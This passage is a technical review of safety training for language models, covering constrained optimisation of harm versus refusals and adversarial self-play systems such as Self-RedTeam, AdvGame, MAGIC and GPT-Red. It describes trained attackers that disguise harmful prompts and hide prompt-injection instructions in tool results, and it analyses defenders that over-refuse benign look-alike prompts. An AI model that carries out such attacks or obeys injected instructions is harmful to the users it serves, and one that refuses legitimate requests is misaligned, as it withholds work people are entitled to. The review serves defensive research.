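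The impossibility result of Mannor and colleagues also does not apply when the helpfulness floor is measured on fixed harmless requests. But this only guarantees that the defender can do about as well as the best fixed policy that meets the floor, and that policy may itself be very harmful against well-disguised attacks.

### A precedent from image classification

Researchers used a floor of this kind for image classifiers before anyone applied it to language models. An attacker slightly changes an image's pixels so that the classifier mislabels it. Training on such images makes the classifier more robust but usually less accurate on ordinary ones. In *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) minimised the error on attacked images subject to a limit on the error on ordinary images. The attacker adapted to the classifier at every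 step but could not alter the ordinary images used to measure the constrained error.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their method correctly classified 85.0% of ordinary images and 50.1% of attacked ones when the limit on the ordinary loss was 0.8. Standard adversarial training got 83.8% and 48.1%. Loosening the limit to 1.0 gave 82.1% and 51.7%, and tightening it to 0.5 gave 86.0% and 48.4%. The multiplier rose early in training, while the classifier violated the constraint, and began to fall several passes through the data later, once the classifier met it.

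Robey and colleagues also tested fixed weights and concluded that the adaptive multiplier was important, but its advantage looks small in their results. With a fixed weight of 0.1, the classifier got 86.4% of ordinary images and 49.5% of attacked ones right. That is 1.4 points better on ordinary images and 0.6 points worse on attacked ones than the adaptive version with a limit of 0.8. Robustness tended to improve as the weight fell, and they tried no weight below 0.1.

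They also show that the multiplier is at most the loss that a classifier with no errors on ordinary images would have under attack, divided by the limit. A stronger attack increases that loss, so it can raise the multiplier without changing the ordinary images that define the constraint, as the disguise did in the table.

*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) used the opposite form, constraining the adversarial loss. The multiplier also grew and then fell almost to zero, apparently because the constraint had already moved the classifier to a region where ordinary training kept it robust. This is unlikely to happen with a language model under attack. Robey and colleagues' attacker could change each pixel only slightly, and an attacked image kept its correct label. An attacker who writes prompts has no such limit, and a disguised attack needs a different response from the harmless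 request it imitates.

### Maximising safety above a helpfulness minimum

Latham and Moharrami develop the theory for language models. Their main concern is to serve one population while guaranteeing a minimum for a protected group, but the same mathematics covers safety and helpfulness, and their experiment maximises safety subject to a helpfulness floor. They attach the KL penalty to the safety objective, so the best policy for a given μ is the one shown earlier. Substituting it into the Lagrangian gives the same kind of function that Huang and colleagues used to solve for λ, with reward and cost exchanged:

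D(μ) = η·E_x[ ln E_y exp((μr(x, y) − c(x, y))/η) ] − μF

D is again convex and has its minimum at μ*. Its slope is the policy's mean reward minus F, and its curvature is the variance in reward among the policy's answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by η.

The algorithm starts at μ = 0 and stops there if the safest policy already meets the floor. Otherwise, it repeatedly computes the best policy for the current μ, measures its mean reward R_μ, and sets

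μ ← μ − (R_μ − F)/L

keeping μ between 0 and an upper bound M. L is an upper bound on the curvature. Because the slope can't change faster than L allows, a step of this size never carries μ past the solution, and the multiplier climbs towards it without overshooting. The contrast with ordinary training is that the policy here adjusts completely to every new μ. After T steps, the shortfall in helpfulness is at most ε + LM/(T + 1), where ε bounds the error in the learned helpfulness scores.

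A cautious variant raises the floor by ε and finds μ by bisection, returning the endpoint whose policy meets the raised floor. That policy then also meets the original floor with the stated confidence. If the variant can't find a policy that meets the raised floor, it reports this and returns nothing, much as HC-RLHF does for harm.

Latham and Moharrami note that a floor on reward, like a limit on cost, needs a fixed zero point. Constraining the improvement over the reference model instead avoids this requirement, and so does setting a minimum share of harmless requests that the defender must answer.

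They used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with about 74,000 training and 7,000 test examples. Each example has a prompt and two answers, with labels for which answer is safer and which is more helpful. They fitted simple linear scorers to these labels and built a reference policy from the probabilities that Alpaca-7B assigns to the two answers. They set the helpfulness floor 70% of the way from the reference policy's helpfulness to the highest helpfulness achievable by choosing between the answers, and ran 1,000 steps.

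| | Reference policy, training data | Constrained policy, training data | Constrained policy, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | −1.90 | −1.60 | −1.60 |
| Helpfulness score | −0.89 | −0.65 | −0.63 |
| Shortfall from the floor | 0.2394 | 0.0006 | 0 |

On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gain of 0.3 in safety means a judge would prefer the new answer on safety roughly 57% of the time. The improvement in both scores is less surprising than it looks, because the reference policy had not been chosen to do well on either, and for some prompts one answer may be better on both. Latham and Moharrami don't report the safety score without the floor, so the results don't show how much the floor reduced safety.

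The experiment tests the algorithm more than it tests safety training, because it only redistributed probability between two existing answers and trained no language model. The step size followed a rule that the theorems don't cover, and the final policy used the average multiplier over the run instead of the last one. The experiment also used the same scorers to guide the policy and to evaluate it. The helpfulness floor covered the same prompts as the safety score. If an attacker wrote some of those prompts, a floor on the average helpfulness of the responses could reward the defender for complying with attacks.

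### Limiting harm and refusals together

A developer can use more than one constraint. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) limits both harmful help in response to harmful prompts and refusals of benign prompts when training models that take images and text. Each limit has its own multiplier. A scorer estimates the probability that an answer gives harmful help, that it refuses, and that it is useful. The dataset, rather than the scorer, labels prompts as harmful or benign, because a scorer's judgements of prompts tend to flag benign requests, and a reward based on them would push the model to refuse everything.

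Each limit is an average over its own group of prompts, so changing the share of attacks doesn't affect either limit. In the disguised-attack example, a rule that at most half of attacks may succeed requires a 50% refusal rate whether attacks make up 20% or 40% of prompts. Total harm still doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2. The harm multiplier does rise if an attack succeeds more often.

Training a model to meet one limit can make the other harder to meet, even when both are achievable. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) shows that an update which teaches a model to refuse harmful prompts also moves benign look-alikes towards refusal. Its remedy, GOAL, keeps the updates from harmful prompts unchanged but removes from the look-alikes' updates any component along the main directions associated with refusal. The model then learns to answer the look-alikes through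 changes in other directions. If any of the look-alikes' update remains after the removal, a small enough step still improves the model's answers to them.

When attacks are disguised, there may be no policy that satisfies both limits. Suppose the defender may answer at most a share e_h of attacks and refuse at most a share e_r of the harmless requests that resemble them. If it can't tell the two apart, it refuses both at the same rate, which must be at least 1 − e_h and at most e_r. This is possible only if e_h + e_r ≥ 1. If it can partly tell them apart, its two refusal rates can differ by at most the total variation distance between the groups, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are. Limits of 10% on both sides therefore require a distance of at least 0.8.

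When the limits conflict, both multipliers grow without bound. For example, suppose there are equal numbers of indistinguishable attacks and look-alikes, with limits of 10% each. If ρ is the refusal rate, the harm violation is 0.9 − ρ and the refusal violation is ρ − 0.1, so they always sum to 0.8. As the multipliers grow, the rest of the objective matters less, and the defender's behavior depends mainly on their ratio. The defender refuses nearly everything when the harm multiplier is clearly larger, which raises the refusal multiplier, and answers nearly everything when it is clearly smaller, which raises the harm multiplier. The ratio therefore tends towards 1, with the two multipliers rising at the same speed.

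The refusal rate ρ at which this happens depends on the step sizes. With equal step sizes, the two violations must be equal, so the defender refuses 50% of both groups. If the harm multiplier's step size is four times the other's, then 4(0.9 − ρ) = ρ − 0.1, and ρ is 74%. A developer might choose step sizes purely for stability and not realise that they also set the priority between reducing harm and reducing refusals.

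Optimisation theory describes the same behaviour for convex problems. *The Augmented Lagrangian Method Can Approximately Solve Convex Optimization* (Dai and Zhang, 2021) proves, under a technical condition, that when the constraints can't all hold, the multipliers are unbounded but the method still approaches the solution with the smallest total violation. The total is the square root of the sum of the squared violations, which in this example is smallest at the even split of 0.4 and 0.4. *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms* (2025) adds that convergence to the closest achievable problem can fail only if the solutions diverge. So a defender whose refusal rate has settled while both multipliers keep rising probably faces conflicting limits, though neural networks don't satisfy the assumptions of either paper.

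An even split is the wrong compromise for severe harms. The developer can prioritize the harm limit by capping only the refusal multiplier. The harm multiplier then keeps rising until the defender meets the harm limit, even if it must exceed the refusal limit to do so. Capping only the harm multiplier prioritizes the refusal limit instead.

### A constraint for every prompt

To stop good results on easy prompts from offsetting bad ones on hard prompts, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, apply constraints to each training prompt instead of to an average. Their safety problem is to keep the model close to a helpful but unsafe reference model on ordinary instructions, subject to two requirements:

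- on every unsafe prompt, the probability of a standard refusal is at least a set minimum
- on every safe prompt, the probability of that refusal is at most a set maximum

Each prompt has its own multiplier, which changes only when the prompt appears in a batch. The multiplier of a safe prompt rises when the model starts refusing it, so the pressures to answer and to refuse can differ between prompts. A quadratic penalty, as in the augmented Lagrangian, adds pressure in proportion to the current violation.

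The base model was Llama-7B, fine-tuned on 1,000 long instruction-answer pairs from Alpaca. The unsafe data came from BeaverTails, a collection of 330,000 labelled prompt-answer pairs. Hounie and colleagues kept about 12,000 samples about violence, financial crime or privacy violations, each labelled unanimously by more than two annotators. Helpfulness in the table is the trained model's length-corrected win rate against the base model on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. A cost model from the Safe RLHF project scored harmlessness on a different dataset.

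| Method | Helpfulness | Refusal of unsafe prompts | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.0% | 0% | 29.9% |
| Average constraint, strict | 41.2% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Average constraint, medium | 44.2% | 70.0% | 88.0% |
| Per-prompt constraints | 45.0% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Per-prompt, slightly relaxed | 46.8% | 73.0% | 76.6% |
| Per-prompt, strongly relaxed | 49.9% | 21.0% | 45.8% |

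At nearly the same level of safety, per-prompt constraints lowered helpfulness by 5 points and the strict average constraint lowered it by almost 9. Per-prompt constraints also reduced the worst violations, which averaged 0.09 among the worst 5% of test samples, compared with 0.31 under an average constraint. In a related experiment on ranking search results, tightening the average constraint did not remove the large violations.

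The relaxed versions allow each prompt's limit to be violated, but add a quadratic penalty for doing so. As with the soft limits discussed earlier, this adds a decay term to each multiplier's update, which stops the multiplier from growing forever when a prompt is mislabelled or its limit cannot be met. Relaxing the limits gave mixed results. The slightly relaxed version refused about as many unsafe prompts as the medium average constraint and was more helpful, but fewer of its answers on the other dataset were harmless.

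These results provide little evidence about over-refusal. The safe prompts were ordinary Alpaca instructions, which are easy to tell from requests about violence or fraud, so the two requirements hardly conflicted. Hounie and colleagues didn't report refusal rates on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and AlpacaEval would probably miss much of the problem because its instructions are also ordinary.

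The method also failed on the first dataset Hounie and colleagues tried, PKU-SafeRLHF-30k. Per-prompt constraints changed the model's probabilities on training samples but left them almost unchanged on test samples, so the team switched to the larger BeaverTails. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the BeaverTails subset they finally used had only about 12,000 samples. Its unanimous labels and narrower range of topics may have mattered more.

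Poor generalisation would be a serious weakness against an adaptive attacker. Hounie and colleagues trained for ten passes through the data, so each prompt's multiplier had several chances to adjust. A new attack has no multiplier yet, and if the attacker writes new prompts for every batch, most will never appear twice. The quadratic penalty would still act on them, but their multipliers would barely adjust. The developer could instead give a multiplier to each type of attack, although a new disguise might not fit any existing type. Per-prompt multipliers seem better suited to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because the developer can reuse a fixed set of these throughout training.

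## Trained attackers: Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, MAGIC and GPT-Red

Since 2025, several groups have trained an attacker model alongside the defender. The attacker writes new prompts for every batch and is rewarded when the defender fails. Average harm should shift faster here than in any of the earlier cases, so this training would be the hardest test of an adjustable multiplier. But the published methods of five such systems (Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, MAGIC, DACE and GPT-Red) describe no adjustable multiplier on the defender. The first four use fixed rewards or pairwise comparisons, and OpenAI has not published the weights it used for GPT-Red.

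The effect of a multiplier against a trained attacker has to be inferred, because the language models trained with a multiplier saw a fixed set of prompts during each run, and the runs with trained attackers didn't use one. Robey and colleagues' image classifiers come closest to combining the two, but the attacker there could only change pixels slightly.

### How each system rewards the defender

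In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one language model play both attacker and defender in a system called Self-RedTeam. As the attacker, the model rewrites a seed prompt, turning a harmful seed into a better-disguised attack and a harmless seed into a prompt that only looks like an attack. It then answers the rewritten prompt as the defender. In each role, the model can reason without the other role seeing that reasoning.

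Separate classifiers judge whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains a fixed amount, r_harm, for a harmless answer and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It also gains r_refusal for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses r_refusal for the opposite. The attacker gets the negative of both rewards, so it can win by getting the defender to give a harmful answer or refuse a harmless prompt. Without harmless seed prompts, the defender could win every round by refusing.

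*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same rewards but trains two separate models in turn, switching every 15 steps. It sets r_harm to 1 and r_refusal to 0.5, uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless seeds, and leaves out the KL penalty. Its judge is Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier that can label an answer safe, unsafe or "controversial", and controversial answers count as harmful. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a later system by some of the same researchers, keeps MAGIC's harm and refusal rewards. The λ in one of its formulas is the weight on the attacker's bonus for variety (1 if the attack succeeds, 0.5 if it fails), not a Lagrange multiplier.

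AdvGame also has two models, but it updates them together. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked is necessarily unsafe as a defender. They add that the attack and defense objectives can interfere with each other, and that a single model trained on both may end up refusing to write attacks at all. Wen and colleagues raise a similar objection about conflicting updates.

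Neither team isolated the effect of sharing parameters. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and a version of AdvGame that also uses numerical rewards. On Qwen2.5-7B, attacks from the WildJailbreak dataset succeeded 22.3% of the time against the AdvGame version and 41.1% of the time against Self-RedTeam. But Paulus and colleagues also changed the attacker's reward, so separating the models may explain only part of the difference.

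In the main version of AdvGame, a judge compares two answers to the same prompt. The more compliant answer wins if the seed is harmless, and the better "deflection" wins if it is harmful. A deflection might, for example, offer safe information on a related subject. Under the judge's instructions, a flat refusal scores 3 to 5 out of 10 and a constructive redirection scores 8 to 10. A defender that can write a good deflection therefore does better by deflecting than by refusing, even against a real attack.

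Paulus and colleagues also chose to have the attacker win when the defender complies with a harmful seed or deflects a harmless one. They didn't give the attacker the exact opposite of the defender's reward because it could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. The KL penalty has a fixed weight of 0.1.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacker model of the same name. The attacker mainly practises prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something a model reads while working for a user, such as an email or a web page. It is rewarded for valid attacks that succeed. The defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it gains little by stopping work whenever something looks suspicious.

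A smaller set of tasks covers ordinary requests for harmful content. A rubric scores how close the defender's answer comes to a maximally harmful one, and the defender's objective is to keep that score low. Wallace and colleagues say the defender should answer safely or refuse "as appropriate", but they describe no separate reward for helpfulness in these tasks. Over-refusal may therefore be harder to prevent here than in prompt injection, where the defender has a task to finish.

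### The price implied by fixed rewards

Fixed rewards also determine how much a harmful answer counts relative to a needless refusal. In MAGIC, the defender earns 1.5 for refusing an attack and −1.5 for giving a harmful answer, a difference of 3. It earns 1.5 for answering a harmless prompt safely and 0.5 for refusing it, a difference of 1. One harmful answer therefore loses as much reward as three needless refusals, and this ratio stays the same throughout training. In general, the ratio is (r_harm + r_refusal)/r_refusal.

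The ratio determines what the defender should do with a group of prompts it can't tell apart. If a fraction a of the group are attacks, refusing the whole group is better when 3a > 1 − a, which means a is above one quarter, and answering the whole group is better when a is below that. No KL penalty holds the defender between these extremes.

Suppose benign look-alikes make up 40% of all prompts. If disguised attacks make up another 10%, they are 20% of the two combined, and the best policy answers everything. If they make up 15%, they are 27%, and the best policy refuses everything. With a limit of 0.1 on the mean harm from answered attacks, the model would not need to refuse any prompts in the first case and would need to refuse only a third of the group in the second. Real training stops well short of the best policy, so the change would be less abrupt, but a small increase in disguised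 attacks could still greatly increase how often the model refuses look-alikes.

If an attacker could disguise harmful prompts perfectly, the defender would do best to refuse every prompt, because half of MAGIC's seeds are harmful. No refusal reward is large enough to prevent this. Refusing becomes better once the share of attacks exceeds r_refusal/(r_harm + 2r_refusal), which approaches one half as r_refusal grows but never reaches it.

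Counting controversial answers as harmful gives the defender another reason to refuse. If the classifier labels an answer to a harmless prompt controversial, the defender earns −0.5, whereas a refusal earns 0.5. Refusing is better on any harmless prompt where the classifier would flag more than half of the defender's answers. Such frequent flagging seems most likely on sensitive but legitimate subjects. Wen and colleagues did not test a more lenient rule, so the size of the effect is unknown.

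Liu and colleagues define the defender as safe on a prompt if its expected reward is at least zero. They prove that this holds for every prompt if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Wen and colleagues prove a stronger version that covers every answer the defender might give, not just the average. Both proofs rely on a refusal earning at least zero, and neither limits how often the defender refuses harmless prompts.

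### Safety gains and needless refusals

Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam lowered attack success by up to 95% on models that had already been through safety training. Its attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. They also say that models trained only on the game's rewards rarely over-refused but were worse at open-ended conversation. Mixing in ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers could reduce this loss of conversational quality.

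Paulus and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with AdvGame on benchmarks including WildJailbreak, XSTest and Arena-Hard. AdvGame-GRPO is the version of AdvGame that uses numerical rewards. WildJailbreak contains harmful prompts and harmless ones written in the style of jailbreaks, while XSTest's harmless prompts contain alarming words. Arena-Hard measures general usefulness.

| Model and training | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | Arena-Hard score |
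|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 100.0% | 82.4% | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 98.4% | 82.8% | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 94.4% | 81.2% | 61.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 25.0% | 58.6% | 98.8% | 84.4% | 33.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 11.5% | 72.8% | 75.6% | 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame | 7.4% | 6.4% | 69.9% | 88.0% | 41.0 |
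| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame-GRPO | 1.7% | 1.5% | 45.6% | 80.8% | 20.7 |

AdvGame made Qwen much safer but reduced its compliance on WildJailbreak by about 6 percentage points. After AdvGame training, Llama stopped complying with nearly 30% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, though it answered more of XSTest's questions. A developer who checked only XSTest would have concluded that over-refusal had decreased.

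Paulus and colleagues blame Llama's weaker attacker, which they think wrote too few difficult harmless prompts. They suggest adding a varied set of such prompts to the training data, but did not test this because they wanted to keep the experiment simple. Their explanation is plausible, since Self-RedTeam showed a similar gap between Qwen and Llama.

It is unclear whether Llama trained with Self-RedTeam refuses too many harmless prompts. Paulus and colleagues trained the model themselves with the public code, and it answered 72.8% of the jailbreak-style harmless prompts. Wen and colleagues reprint figures from the original Self-RedTeam paper, in which the Llama model answered 93.6%. The two evaluations also used different judges.

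Low attack success alone is weak evidence that a defender is good. Paulus and colleagues also tested LifelongSA, an earlier system that alternated between training an attacker and a defender, starting from a closely related Llama model. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it 0.1% of the time, but it answered only 11.2% of the harmless prompts.

Fixed test prompts can also make a defender look safer than it is. When Paulus and colleagues ran automated attacks that adapted to AdvGame's finished Qwen defender, two methods that write readable prompts succeeded 7.2% and 10.0% of the time, down from 45.0% and 48.8% on the original model. A third method, which searches for unreadable strings, still succeeded 25.3% of the time. AdvGame's attacker writes only natural language, so its defender never trained against such strings. A trained attacker also may not rediscover known attacks. A well-known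 collection of jailbreaks from the internet still succeeded 42.0% of the time against the Llama defender, compared with 49.3% before training.

### Which harmless prompts the defender sees

Wen and colleagues tested simpler versions of MAGIC. One trained the defender on plain harmful and harmless prompts, with no attacker. Another used an attacker that was trained on example attacks and then frozen. A third trained both models but skipped that first stage of the attacker's training. All of these versions kept the refusal reward, so the results don't show how much it contributes. The table gives WildJailbreak results from their detailed comparisons.

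| Training | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: harmless prompts answered | Llama: attack success | Llama: harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1% | 99.2% | 65.9% | 99.2% |
| No attacker | 2.4% | 49.6% | 7.3% | 51.2% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 2.8% | 68.0% |
| Trained attacker, no initial lessons | 8.0% | 87.6% | 4.1% | 84.0% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 28.1% | 95.6% |

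(Some figures differ elsewhere in the paper. Attack success on Qwen with no attacker also appears as 12.7%, and attack success on Llama with full MAGIC as 14.7%.)

The defender trained without an attacker refused about half of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, but on Qwen it answered 99.6% of XSTest's plain harmless prompts, more than the original model. It had apparently learned to treat a jailbreak's style as a reason to refuse. A refusal reward prevents unnecessary refusals only on the kinds of harmless prompts that appear in training. Gupta and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest the same.

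Full MAGIC answered the most harmless prompts of any trained version, but it also let through more attacks. On Llama, moving from a frozen attacker to full MAGIC raised the share of harmless prompts answered by 28 points and attack success by 25. The defender may have mostly become more permissive rather than better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. If each version had trained under the same limit on harm, the refusal rates would be easier to compare.

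Further training of the attacker improved safety in AdvGame but not in MAGIC. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against AdvGame's Qwen defender when it trained against an attacker that kept learning, compared with 16.6% when the attacker was frozen after learning only the output format. The defender's usefulness barely changed. The two results may differ because MAGIC's frozen attacker had already been trained on attacks, while AdvGame's had not.

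### Waves of attacks in GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues provide direct evidence that attacks come in waves. In a controlled experiment, they tracked how often the attacker succeeded against one defender as both trained. Each time the attacker found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the success rate fell until the attacker found another. The strategies became more complex as training went on, and the defender's resistance to attacks it had not trained on rose fairly steadily.

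A multiplier that responded to attack success during training would therefore rise and fall even while the defender was getting better overall. The length of the waves matters as much as their height. Suppose mean cost J swings smoothly between 0 and 0.2 around a limit of 0.1. If each full cycle lasts T steps, the plain dual update moves the multiplier λ up and down by

α × 0.1 × T / 2π

With the worked example's step size of α = 0.1 and λ centred on 2, a 100-step cycle moves λ by only 0.16 in each direction, and refusals of look-alikes stay between 22% and 24%. A 1,000-step cycle moves λ between about 0.4 and 3.6, and refusals swing between 14% and 36%. Refusals peak a quarter of a cycle after the attacks do.

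The PI controller from the earlier example, with gains of 5 and 0.02, would do worse on the short cycle, moving λ by about 0.5 in each direction. On the long cycle it would move λ by about 0.6, and λ would peak within a tenth of a cycle of when the attacks peak. The right gains depend on how quickly the defender learns to resist new attacks. A defender that trains alongside its attacker can start learning at once, which should keep the waves shorter than if it waited for the next round of training.

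The waves may also fade. Wen and colleagues saved attackers and defenders at different stages of MAGIC's training and tested them against one another. The attacker improved early on, but as the defender adapted, it found fewer ways to improve. They interpret this as the game approaching equilibrium. If so, λ would have more time to settle later in the run, though an attacker that could no longer generate new kinds of attack would produce the same pattern.

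AdvGame smooths training in another way. It generates prompts and answers with a moving average of each model's recent weights, so neither side reacts fully to its opponent's latest change. Removing the averaging raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 49.5%. But in AdvGame-GRPO, adding it raised attack success on the same test from 22.3% to 55.6%. That version had also shown much larger swings in reward during training. The effect of averaging therefore depends on the training algorithm.

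### When attackers keep using the same few attacks

In early tests with a single defender, GPT-Red's attacker often settled on one narrow class of attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker's prompts were varied at first but also converged on a few themes, even when the seeds had little in common.

Such a collapse could lower the multiplier λ even though other attacks may still work. Once the defender resists the strategy the attacker uses most, J falls and so does λ. When the attacker later finds another attack that works, J jumps again, and the lower λ penalizes the defender less for failing.

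OpenAI's remedy was to train the attacker against many defenders that were robust to different attacks, so that it had to look for each one's weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many attacks failed to transfer, which shows that the attacker had found different strategies for different models. A defender trained on the combined attacks would see more types at once, so its average cost should change less when it learns to resist any one of them. If the costs of nine attack types varied independently and by the same amount, their average would vary a third as much as each one. Real attack types are probably related, so the reduction would be smaller.

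Yu and colleagues define the problem more precisely. They sort attacks into 120 cells by 12 kinds of risk and 10 styles of attack, and say the attacker has collapsed when its attacks are concentrated in a few cells. They also describe a related problem, forgetting, where old attacks start working again because the defender is no longer trained against them. They measure forgetting by replaying attacks that once succeeded and calculating how much their success rate has risen.

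DACE gives the attacker a bonus for using neglected cells and trains the defender on a mixture of new and old attacks. To choose the old attacks, it tracks how often each has succeeded, gradually discounts older results, and favours attacks that are probably still dangerous. Yu and colleagues report that this improved robustness to unfamiliar attacks without reducing general capabilities.

Replaying old attacks would also make a multiplier easier to adjust, because new attacks would change J less. If half of each batch is replayed attacks, new ones can change J by at most half as much as they otherwise would. But DACE replays the most dangerous old attacks, which would keep J higher than a random selection would. A developer using such a batch to update λ might need to weight the samples or measure J on a separate set of prompts.

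### GPT-5.6 trained against a finished attacker

In a prompt-injection test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). To train the attacker, Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as OpenAI had recently used for the reinforcement learning of a production model.

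OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, its newest model in July 2026. GPT-Red had already finished its own training, so its strategy did not adapt to GPT-5.6 during the run. In this respect the process was closer to Safe RLHF's rounds of human red-teaming than to joint training, though GPT-Red was automated and could produce far more attacks.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in a user's own message. It resisted 95.9% of one family of especially strong attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. When Wallace and colleagues tested the finished model in scenarios that neither it nor GPT-Red had trained on, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded.

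They also trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of some attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It resisted between 50% and 89% of the stronger attacks and of attacks in task categories left out of training. These results are a better guide to how it would handle new attacks than the 0.05% figure, which comes from the kind of attack it had trained against.

OpenAI says it also tested for over-refusal and found that normal capabilities were unaffected. It has not published the figures, so outsiders can't compare GPT-5.6's over-refusal with that of AdvGame or MAGIC. The claim is credible for prompt injection because the defender was rewarded for finishing legitimate tasks, but it is harder to extend to requests for harmful content, on which GPT-Red had trained less.

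### Limiting what the attacker can change

All these systems restrict the attacker, which also limits how much it can change average harm. GPT-Red can usually edit only one tool result or a small set of unimportant files. Automated checks reject invalid attacks, which earn no reward. In tasks about harmful content, Wallace and colleagues also reject implausible conversations and prompts that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a translation or similar change. If training used a Lagrange multiplier, this second filter would also exclude prompts that raise the harm score of almost any answer.

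Other filters keep a rewritten prompt faithful to its seed. Self-RedTeam rewards the attacker if the new prompt matches its seed in being harmful or harmless, and penalises it otherwise. In AdvGame, an unfaithful prompt can never rank above a faithful one, and the defender learns nothing from unfaithful prompts. These rules keep the mix of attacks and harmless prompts close to what the developer chose.

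MAGIC's published reward has no such rule, although its instructions tell the attacker to preserve the seed's intent. If the attacker turned a harmless seed into a harmful prompt, the defender would lose reward for correctly refusing it, because the reward for refusing is based on the original seed. This could teach the defender to answer some attacks. Such rewrites would also raise the real share of attacks above the intended half.

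Even with perfect filters, the attacker can still raise J substantially. If half of all prompts are attacks, and a harmful answer has a cost of 1 and any other answer a cost of 0, then raising attack success from 5% to 95% raises J from 0.025 to 0.475. The filters can keep the number of attacks fixed and exclude some unrealistic ones, but they can't stop the attacker from finding more effective ones.

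Researchers have also used multipliers to constrain the attacker. Building on *DiveR-CT* (2024), *RedRFT* (2025) uses one to limit gibberish in the attacker's prompts and updates it from the latest samples. Limiting gibberish this way is easier than limiting the defender's harm, because the amount of gibberish depends directly on what the attacker writes. The defender can affect it only by changing which prompts succeed. If the multiplier rises too far, the attacker may avoid gibberish more than it needs to, but the defender has no direct reason to refuse more.

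### Fixed penalties compared with a multiplier

A fixed refusal penalty, like a fixed multiplier, can't wind up, but it also can't adjust when attacks change. The defender keeps learning from new attacks, but if it can't stop them, MAGIC still penalizes a harmful answer only as much as three needless refusals, however high J rises. MAGIC also penalizes all harmful answers equally, so a shift from mild to severe harm wouldn't change the defender's incentives. A multiplier on a graded cost would adjust automatically, though it might adjust too much.

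AdvGame's results on Llama also show that refusals of harmless prompts can rise sharply without a multiplier. A similar rise in a run with a multiplier could easily be mistaken for windup when the cause was a lack of difficult harmless prompts in training. To separate the two causes, a developer could train two defenders against the same kind of attacker, one with an adjustable multiplier and one with its weight fixed at that multiplier's average, and test both throughout training on the same set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.
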